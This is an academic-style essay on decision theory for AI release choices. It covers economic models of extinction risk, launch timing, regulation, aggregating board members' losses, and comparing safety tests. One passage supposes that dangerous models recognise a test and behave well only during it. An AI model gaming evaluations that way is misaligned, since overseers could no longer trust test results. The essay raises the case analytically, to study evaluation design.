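Some economists have written down a loss for decisions of this kind. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT), where g is 10%, and the probability of survival is exp(−δT). All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, which keeps the mathematics simple. Society maximises

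exp(−δT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT)),

where u is the utility of being alive with a given level of consumption, and being dead has a utility of 0. Setting the derivative to zero shows that society should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and need extra money less.

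How fast it rises depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is worth the same whether she is rich or poor. If γ is 2 or 3, it is worth much less to the rich. The utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1,

with the constant ū set so that a year of life is worth 6 today. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

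| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Every row assumes the same growth and the same yearly danger, so people who disagree only about γ would accept chances of extinction ranging from 1 in 3 to 1 in 50. The decision also depends on the facts. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the present value of 6, so society shouldn't use the AI for any γ in the table.

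Jones also has a model in which the danger comes once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
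| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk, because present consumption already gives a utility of 6 and no amount of consumption can give more than 7. Ordinary growth would bring the discounted average up to 6.5 anyway, so the AI adds only 0.5, and 0.5/7 is 7.1%. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because they add years of utility instead of raising the utility of each year.

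Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the limit. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then destroys more value. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because lower mortality makes the future population larger and society cares more about those people.

Jones points out that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is worse, so they would accept less risk than the table allows. No value of γ would represent this view.

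### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks what society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000.

The full model must allow for safety spending achieving little. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, and people care only about their own lives. Safety spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

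| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of a life is $15 million | 20.2% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Halving the value of a life has the same effect as halving the chance of extinction because only the product of the two matters, as with Kaur's number of trials. So nobody could tell from a low budget whether an official doubted the danger or put a lower value on lives.

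Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was low and the spending ineffective. The average best amount was 8.1% of GDP.

Past behaviour gives some idea of what people will pay to reduce a risk of death. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones uses this as a benchmark but warns that few people would call the amount optimal.

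Surveys could measure attitudes more directly, but they would have to ask how much risk people consider acceptable. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. These are estimates of probability, and two researchers who both answered 5% might disagree completely about whether that risk is acceptable. A survey about acceptable risk would also have to describe the benefits, or respondents would each imagine their own. By the figures in Jones's earlier paper, a respondent with a γ of 2 should answer 4.9% if she pictures faster growth, and 29% if she pictures longer lives as well.

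### When to launch

Bostrom's paper gives the largest benefits of any of these models. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

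(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97%. This limit depends on a forecast about medicine as much as on values. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

Besides launching now or never, people can delay the launch, and safety research may reduce the danger in the meantime. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show how long people should wait if safety research cuts the danger by 1% or 50% a year.

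| What people value | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life equally | Launch at once | Wait 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 3.2 years |
| The same, and each added year is worth a little less than the last | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 3.6 years |

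If safety progress is slow, discounting the future changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and assuming a better life after launch changes it back. If progress is fast, the same changes move the launch date by less than a year. People with very different values could therefore agree on a date if they expected fast progress, but if they expected slow progress, the date each preferred would depend almost entirely on their values.

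People who share these assumptions may still want different launch dates. The old and the ill might die during a long delay, and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that all three groups should prefer an earlier launch than young people with comfortable lives should. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

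All of this leaves out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom defers the impersonal analysis, which would count them, to future work. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said society obviously shouldn't base decisions on the person-affecting view. Someone replied that governments normally use a much narrower basis, since they care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. This describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are right.

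### A developer's loss and society's

These models describe the best choice for society or for everyone alive, but a company usually decides whether to release an AI model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how companies' choices differ from the best choice for society. The economy in their model has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back.

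A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × D.

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. D is the discounted loss from being stuck with the harmful technology. Each year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one, so μ falls and more sectors should switch.

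Their numerical example starts μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. The rate λ is 5% a year and η is one half. A disaster does yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the switch should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. A better technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them.

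A private firm uses the same rule but counts only the damage it would bear itself. In one version of the example, this is the square root of the social damage, so a firm in the most dangerous sector counts damage of about 2.2 times its output instead of 5 times. With the slower-growing technology, the formula implies that this sector should switch after about 43 years, but the firm switches after about 31.

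A tax could correct this if it equalled the expected difference between the social and the private damage. To set this tax, the government would need to know the social damage in each sector, which requires the loss function that people disagree about. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder rule that bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until some date. They prove that a suitable ban of this kind is better than leaving firms alone, but the government still has to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous.

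In the release decision, suppose that society loses 1,000 from a bad release but the company loses only 100, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose also that the company bears the whole loss of 10 from a needless delay. It would then release if the chance of a bad outcome were below about 9%, compared with 1% for society. If it bore only 1 of the 10, its loss ratio would be 100, the same as society's, so it would make the same choice as society. Companies rarely capture the whole benefit of their products, so for moderate harms it isn't obvious that they are too eager to release. It is much clearer for catastrophes, because the company's loss is capped however large the harm.

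Extinction is a special case because the developer's own staff would die too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* nevertheless concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than humanity should. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since safer methods could persuade such actors to go ahead with deployment.

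### Losses without a limit

In Jones's models, the worst possible outcome is that everyone dies, which has a large but finite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows what can go wrong when a model puts no limit on the loss.

1. Ask how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption, for certain, in the future. With the utility function that Jones uses, an extra unit is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. This becomes enormous as c approaches zero, so the answer depends on the average of c^(−γ) over everything that might happen.

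2. Write future consumption as exp(y), where y is total growth. The value of the extra unit is then exp(−γy), which rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative. If y has a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, disasters become improbable even faster than that, and the average is finite.

3. In practice nobody knows the spread, and people have to estimate it from a limited amount of data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data produces a distribution with a "fat" tail, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls more slowly than exponentially.

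4. The value of the extra unit now grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough.

Taken literally, this means that people should give up almost everything they have now to secure a little more for the future. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by adding a parameter that makes the answer finite. The parameter is similar to the value of a life, but for the end of civilisation or the natural world. He thinks it is "presumably very big", and the recommended policy depends heavily on it.

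William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman was right that the choice of distribution is important, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Elsewhere, Nordhaus attributes the extreme case, an infinite expected loss, to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure, so a thinner tail or a cap on the loss is enough to prevent it.

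A simple series shows how this works. Suppose the loss is the number of deaths, and that releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Now put a cap on the loss, so that any larger disaster counts only as much as the cap.

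| Cap | Expected loss of release |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 4.1 |
| 8 billion | 7.9 |
| 1 trillion | 10.1 |
| No cap | Infinite |

Delay has an expected loss of just under 10. A developer who caps the loss at 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive, should therefore release the model. A cap of a trillion, which makes sense only if future people count, leads to delay instead. Choosing a cap therefore reopens the dispute about future generations.

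How much this matters depends on the shape of the tail. If each tenfold increase in deaths were 20 times less likely, the series would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 2, and the developer wouldn't need a cap. This is the sort of case Nordhaus had in mind. If each tenfold increase were only half as likely, the expected loss would reach 11 with a cap of just 10,000. The evidence about a new frontier model includes very few disasters of any size, so it does little to show which tail is right.

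A cap of 1 million also makes the death of a million people count the same as the death of everyone. Someone who chose that cap to make the calculation work would be making a moral judgement that hardly anyone would accept if she stated it openly.

### Can the losses be averaged?

If board members can't agree on a loss function, they might average their individual ones. The best argument for this is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the members of a group and the group as a whole all obey the axioms of expected utility, that they accept the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the same is true of losses.

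The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even equal weights are hard to define because the result depends on the scale of each person's losses. In the first section, one board member assigned losses of 1,000 to a bad release and 10 to a needless delay, while the other assigned 100,000 and 10. A simple average gives 50,500 and 10, so the board should release only if the probability of danger is below about 0.02%. But the second member could divide both his losses by 100, to 1,000 and 0.1, without changing any of his choices. The averages would then be 1,000 and 5.05, and the limit would rise to about 0.5%. The board would then release a model with a 0.3% chance of danger, which it would have held back under the first limit.

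To decide between these averages, the board would have to know whether the second member minds catastrophes more than his colleague does or minds delays less, and it can't learn this from his choices. Measuring everyone's losses in money would give a common scale, but it would also give the rich more weight, because they will usually pay more than poor people to avoid the same harm.

Harsanyi's theorem is also usually about people's own interests, whereas board members are judging what would be bad for the world. If the second member's loss is larger because he counts future generations, averaging the members' losses gives those generations a weight that depends on how many members happen to care about them.

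Averaging has a different problem when people also disagree about probabilities. In the following example, member A thinks danger is fairly likely but not very harmful, and member B thinks it is fairly unlikely but very harmful.

| | Probability of danger | Loss from a bad release | Expected loss of release | Expected loss of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5% | 100 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Member B | 0.05% | 10,000 | 5 | 10.0 |
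| Average probability and average loss | 2.525% | 5,050 | 127.5 | 9.7 |

Both members want to release the model. But if the board averages their probabilities, averages their losses and multiplies the two averages, the result favors delay. This happens because the calculation combines A's probability with B's loss, and neither member believes that combination.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this isn't limited to simple averages. They considered groups that form their probabilities only from the members' probabilities and their utilities only from the members' utilities. Such a group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and must never choose an option when every member prefers another. It can meet these conditions in every case only if it takes its probabilities from one member alone. Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 with Savage's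 axioms. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, a group that obeys the axioms and always respects unanimous preferences must have the same preferences as one of its members.

The board could avoid the conflict by averaging the members' expected losses, which gives 5 for release and about 9.7 for delay. An option that every member prefers will always have the lowest average. But the board would then have no single probability that the model is dangerous, and no single loss function that measures how bad a disaster would be.

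Another response is to question whether the board should respect this kind of unanimity. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each prefers fighting to running away, but only because he is confident that he will win, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and his colleagues therefore require a group to follow unanimous preferences only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, the board can again average probabilities and utilities separately.

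Members A and B are in much the same position as the duellists. A would oppose release if she shared B's view of the harm, and B would oppose it if he shared A's view of the probability. Their agreement is therefore a weak reason to release the model. Even so, the chair would have to tell the board that its average opinion was to delay, although every member had voted for release.

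## Can decision rules be compared while the loss is left open?

A board that can't agree on a loss function could ask its safety team to report only what the tests show, and let each member apply her own losses. In the 1950s, statisticians and philosophers argued about whether anyone can evaluate evidence in this neutral way. Later work has shown to what extent people can choose between tests and forecasts before they settle on a loss.

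### Reporting evidence without a loss

Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, thought scientists could do without Wald's framework. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), he objected to colleagues who treated significance tests, which measure how badly data fit a hypothesis, as procedures leading to "decisions" in Wald's sense. He also criticized the "error of the second kind", a term Jerzy Neyman used for failing to reject a false hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that an AI model is acceptable, this error means releasing a dangerous one. Neyman defended the concept in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* and traced the idea of attaching a loss to faulty judgements to Laplace and Gauss, long before Wald.

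Another statistician, John Tukey, gave a dinner talk on the subject in 1955. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, reports that Tukey worried decision theory would take over all of statistics and wanted to keep decisions apart from conclusions. To decide is to "act for the present as if" something were true, while a conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until they find unusually strong evidence against it. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, finds the distinction clear as a description but not clear enough to tell a researcher which method to use. The same difficulty arises in AI evaluations, where "This model can't help a novice make a pathogen" has the form of a conclusion, but a developer wants it by the release date and will act on it at once.

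In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments even when drawing conclusions. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

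Three years later, Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so if the laboratory accepts or rejects the batch, it will serve one of them badly. The strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. She should report a probability, so that the doctor and the vet can each apply their own losses.

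Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that the scientist doesn't have to accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving any probability for them.

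The dispute also arises when scientists advise governments. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends a stronger version of it. Her version accounts for the different forms in which advisers must report results, and it draws on the difference between private and public decisions. The form of a report can matter for AI too, because a safety team that may only call a model's risk "low" or "high" has to choose a cut-off, and that cut-off implies a loss ratio.

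Jeffrey's division of labour works quite well for a board whose safety team can give it a probability. Members with different loss ratios can vote differently on the same probability, and the team doesn't have to choose between their ratios. But the team must choose its tests before it can report a probability, and that choice may depend on the losses.

### Two tests and a range of ratios

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman suggests that analysts who don't know the right utility function can work out what happens under a class of them, or compare a few plausible candidates. She thinks critics who reject decision theory because nobody can agree on a utility function often go on to judge decisions anyway, and so assume a decision problem without stating it. She notes that many studies of people working with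 AI draw conclusions about how good the decisions were without defining what would have been optimal.

One of her readers replied that a model built on very noisy data may be little better than a vague guess, and that people can easily become overconfident in such a model. This is a fair warning about the probabilities, but it applies less to the losses, because trying a range of losses shows how much the answer depends on a guess.

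Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% probability that its model is dangerous, and can pay for one of two tests. Test A, the one from the first section, misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of acceptable ones. Test B misses only 5% of dangerous models but flags 40% of acceptable ones. Let a needless delay have a loss of 1 and a bad release a loss of L, so that L is the loss ratio. The expected loss of following test A is

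0.01 × 0.20 × L + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.002L + 0.099.

The same calculation for the other rules gives the following table.

| Rule | Expected loss | Best when the loss ratio is |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 0.01L | Below about 12 |
| Follow test A | 0.002L + 0.099 | From 12 to 198 |
| Follow test B | 0.0005L + 0.396 | From 198 to 1,188 |
| Always delay | 0.99 | Above 1,188 |

Compared with test A, test B prevents 0.0015 more bad releases per decision on average and causes 0.297 more needless delays. Test B is worth using instead of test A if a bad release is at least 0.297/0.0015 = 198 times as bad as a needless delay.

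The table doesn't require a value of L, and it may be enough to settle a disagreement. For example, board members with ratios of 20 and 150 should both choose test A. It doesn't settle the disagreement between the two members in the first section who entered 1,000 and 100,000 for a bad release. Their ratios are 100 and 10,000, so the first should use test A and the second should delay without testing.

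### When one test is better for every loss

Neither of these tests is better for all loss ratios, but in some pairs one test is at least as good as the other at every ratio. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that this happens exactly when the other test is a noisier version of the first. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) describes an experiment, such as a test, as a rule that gives each possible result a probability in each state. One experiment is a noisier version of another if someone could imitate it by randomly altering the other's results without knowing the state.

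Blackwell's theorem states that one test leads to an expected loss at least as low as another's for every loss function, set of actions and starting probabilities if and only if the second test is a noisier version of the first. Half of the theorem is easy to see, because anyone who has the first test could add the noise to its results and do exactly as well as with the second. More surprisingly, if adding noise cannot turn the first test into the second, then the second is better for at least one decision.

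The theorem can rule out a test that looks attractive. Suppose test C misses 15% of dangerous models and flags 40% of acceptable ones. A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might prefer it to test A, which misses 20%, but she would do better to run test A, delay every model that fails, and also delay a random third of those that pass. This would miss about 13% of dangerous models and still flag 40% of acceptable ones. Test C is therefore worse than test A for every loss ratio, and the board can reject it without discussing values.

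Randomly overriding one test's results can't make it match the other's error rates. To cut test A's misses to 5%, the developer would have to delay three quarters of the models that pass, which would raise its false alarms to 77.5% of acceptable models, compared with 40% for test B. To cut test B's false alarms to 10%, she would have to ignore three quarters of the failing results, which would raise its misses to about 76% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for test A. So each test must be better under some losses, as the table shows.

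If testing is free, running both tests is at least as good as running only one, whatever the loss function. Suppose the tests' errors are independent for models in the same state. With a loss ratio of 100, it is best to release the model unless it fails both tests, which lowers the expected loss from 0.30 with test A alone to 0.28. With a ratio of 500, it is best to release the model only if it passes both, which lowers the expected loss from 0.65 with test B alone to 0.51. The developer can therefore order both tests before choosing a ratio, though she will need at least a rough one to decide whether to release a model that passes only one test.

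The theorem also needs a complete list of states and the error rates in each. Test A beats test C if the only states are "dangerous" and "acceptable". But if some dangerous models can recognise test A and behave well during it, but can't recognise test C, there is a third state in which test C may be much better. The theorem would then no longer rank test A above test C, and a developer who had already discarded test C based on the two-state list would have made a mistake.

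### Estimating the break-even ratio from data

The break-even ratio of 198 depends on error rates that a laboratory would have to estimate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating such rates and applies it to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, a judge either released the person on a signature or demanded cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula.

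The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. AI developers have the same difficulty with models they hold back. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly overcome this by using the random assignment of recommendations to cases, which means that the cases with and without a recommendation contain, on average, the same share of people who would have behaved well. If the judge correctly releases three percentage points fewer of them in one group, she must have demanded needless bail from three points more. They can therefore calculate the difference between the groups in each kind of error, but not how many needless bail decisions either group contains.

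The analysts found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also asked whether the formula would do better than the judge if it made the decisions itself. The formula had never decided on its own, so the data give only an upper and a lower bound on the difference in expected loss. The analysts calculated these bounds for loss ratios from 0.01 to 100 and tested at each ratio whether the formula or the judge was clearly better.

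Their ratio divides the loss from needless bail by the loss from a missed offence, the reverse of the ratio used for releases. For new violent crimes, the judge did better than the formula if this ratio was at least 0.35, meaning that a violent crime is at most about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. For missed court dates, the judge did better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Outside these ranges the result was ambiguous, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as needless bail, so for them the experiment doesn't settle whether the judge or the formula did better on violent crime.

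The same approach shows how uncertain the figure of 198 might be. Suppose a laboratory runs each test on a different set of 100 dangerous models, and test A misses 20 while test B misses 5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Even if the laboratory knows the false alarm rates exactly, the ratio at which test B becomes better than test A could be anywhere from about 124 to 490. A board member with a ratio of 100 can still choose test A, and one with a ratio of 600 can prefer test B to test A, but one with a ratio of 300 needs more data to decide between them.

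Even a hundred dangerous models is an optimistic number, and no developer could randomly assign hundreds of frontier releases. The method also leaves out some of the loss. In their main analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues give every correct decision a loss of zero and judge a decision only by what the person would have done if released on a signature. They acknowledge that the right decision might also depend on what that person would have done under cash bail.

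### Forecasts made before anyone chooses a loss

Jeffrey wanted scientists to supply probabilities that would serve the doctor and the vet equally well. Computer scientists have since worked out when an algorithm can learn such probabilities from data. The difficulty is that an algorithm that learns to minimise one loss may discard information that matters for another. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Omnipredictors* with two measurements per case. The best straight line for separating positive from negative cases tilts as the penalty for missing a positive changes, and knowing the line for one penalty is not enough to work out the line for another.

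They define an omnipredictor as a predictor that people can train once and then use with any loss from a large family. After choosing a loss, the user takes each prediction, treats it more or less as a true probability, and picks the best action. The guarantee is that

expected loss of these actions ≤ expected loss of the best rule in C + a small error,

where C is a set of comparison rules that someone fixes in advance. The best rule in C can be a different one for each loss, and the omnipredictor has to keep up with all of them.

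It does this through a property called multicalibration, which researchers introduced to prevent unfair treatment of minority groups. A predictor is calibrated if about 2% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 2% turn out positive, and likewise for other probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues also require that, among cases that receive the same prediction, no rule in C has more than a tiny correlation with the outcome. A user could exploit a larger correlation to make better decisions. Without one, no rule in C can do noticeably better than decisions based on the predictions, whichever loss in the family the user has.

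The family contains all convex losses that don't change too steeply, which excludes unlimited losses. A loss is convex if a compromise between two actions never has a higher loss than the average of the two actions' losses. The loss for the release decision is convex if it consists only of a fixed loss for each kind of error, so one omnipredictor could serve board members with very different loss ratios. With a restricted release, the loss might not be convex, for example if the restrictions cost a lot and the model leaks anyway. Gopalan and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail for losses that aren't convex.

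*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes later research into more efficient methods and wider families of losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) starts from existing forecasts and gives conditions under which an algorithm can learn a single correction to them that does about as well as any other in a given class on every decision task. A safety team could apply such a correction to its old risk scores if it had enough outcomes to learn from.

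These guarantees apply to cases drawn from a stable population, but new AI models don't come from one. Another line of research makes no assumption about where the cases come from. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day to a user whose utility function she doesn't know. They compare the user's total loss over T days with the loss if the forecaster had announced the overall frequency of rain every day. They call the excess "regret", although it compares two series of forecasts rather than two actions in one state.

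A forecaster who does well by squared error can still leave some users with large regret. Calibrated forecasts protect every user, but forecasters need a long time to become well calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define a new measure, the largest regret under any bounded scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. They give a method that keeps this measure to about √T over T days, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero for every user.

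With a yes-or-no outcome, the worst scoring rule is at most twice as bad as the worst one from a simple family in which each rule has a single threshold probability. This fits the earlier finding that a decision with two states and two actions needs only a loss ratio. With four or more possible outcomes, no family with a finite number of parameters can play the same role. A forecaster can also be well calibrated about each outcome separately and still leave some users with a large regret. A safety team that forecasts no harm, minor harm, severe harm and catastrophe would face both problems.

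Announcing the average every day is also a weak standard. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, compare the forecaster with predictors that use information about each case, and prove that no forecaster can then keep regret low for every user. Even when the comparison includes only two very simple predictors, for any forecasting method there is a sequence of cases and a loss between 0 and 1 for which the average regret is at least 1/12, however long the forecaster continues. The proof uses losses that jump at a threshold, because someone can wait until the outcomes are in and pick the threshold at which the forecaster did worst.

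The release decision has this kind of loss, because a small change in the probability can switch the action from release to delay. Liu and colleagues prove that protection is possible for all losses that meet a smoothness condition called mixability, such as squared error. A second exception, which applies when the forecaster has a finite list of bounded losses beforehand, would help the board more. She can then protect users whose loss is on the list, and the bound on their regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With two comparison predictors, going from ten candidate losses to a thousand raises the bound by about 60%. So the board wouldn't have to agree on one loss ratio, but it would have to list the candidates in advance.

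None of this helps much when there are few cases. Suppose a developer has made 50 releases and assigns a loss of 1 to a bad release and 0.01 to a needless delay. Ignoring constant factors, a regret of √50 averages 0.14 per release, or 14 times the loss from a needless delay. It would take 10,000 releases to bring the average down to 0.01. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day reaches 10,000 in 27 years, but frontier developers release only a few models a year.

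### Deep uncertainty

In the two-test example, the developer knew the probability of danger and was unsure only about the loss. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for harder cases, in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. They call this deep uncertainty. Planners have used the method for problems such as water supply under climate change.

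Analysts usually begin with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They simulate it in many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it performs badly, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and simulate it again. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most futures to one that does best in a single expected future.

A very small version for the release decision has nine futures, one for each combination of three probabilities of danger and three loss ratios. The table shows which of the four rules does best in each future.

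| Probability of danger | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Release | Test A | Test B |
| 1% | Release | Test A | Test B |
| 5% | Test A | Test B | Delay |

Each rule is best in at least one future, so the analysts need a target to compare them. Suppose they want a rule with a lower expected loss than always delaying, since otherwise there is little point in testing. Releasing without a test meets this target in four of the nine futures, test A in six and test B in eight. Test B misses it only in the bottom right corner, where the probability of danger is 5% and the loss ratio is 1,000. Its expected loss there is 2.88, compared with 0.95 for delay.

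Once the analysts know where test B fails, they can try to repair the plan. Running both tests and releasing the model only if it passes both lowers the expected loss in that corner to 0.94, assuming the tests' errors are independent. The new plan then beats delay in all nine futures. It also has the smallest maximum regret of the five rules, so a board that prefers that criterion would choose it too.

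The result of this method depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. When the probability of danger is 5%, the new plan beats delay only up to a loss ratio of about 1,030. If a board member who cares about future generations insists on adding a ratio of 10,000, the plan's expected loss in the worst future is 5.4 and it fails the target. Counting futures also gives each of them the same weight, although nobody decided that a ratio of 1,000 was as credible as a ratio of 100. The method is most useful for finding where a plan fails and suggesting better ones. The board can use it without agreeing on a loss, but must still agree on which losses are too extreme to consider.

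### Uncertainty about one's own loss

A board member may not know her own loss ratio because she hasn't thought about it for long enough. She could then treat the ratio like any other unknown quantity and give it a probability distribution. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do this for the designer of an AI agent in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They assume that the designer could write down her preferences exactly if she had enough time, and they call her initial uncertainty about the result specification uncertainty. They model the reward function that represents her preferences as random and measure an agent's performance by its average over the reward functions she might end up with.

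Suppose the board member thinks her ratio is equally likely to be 50 or 1,000. If a needless delay always has a loss of 1, the average loss from a bad release is 525, and she should choose test B. Its expected loss is about 0.66.

She can also calculate how much it would help to decide on the ratio before choosing a test. With a ratio of 50 she would choose test A, for an expected loss of 0.20, and with a ratio of 1,000 she would choose test B, for an expected loss of 0.90. The average is 0.55, so deciding first would reduce her expected loss by 0.11, or about a tenth of the loss from a needless delay. It isn't worth doing if it would hold up the release for more than a tenth of that delay. No other method in this section shows how much further reflection about values is worth.

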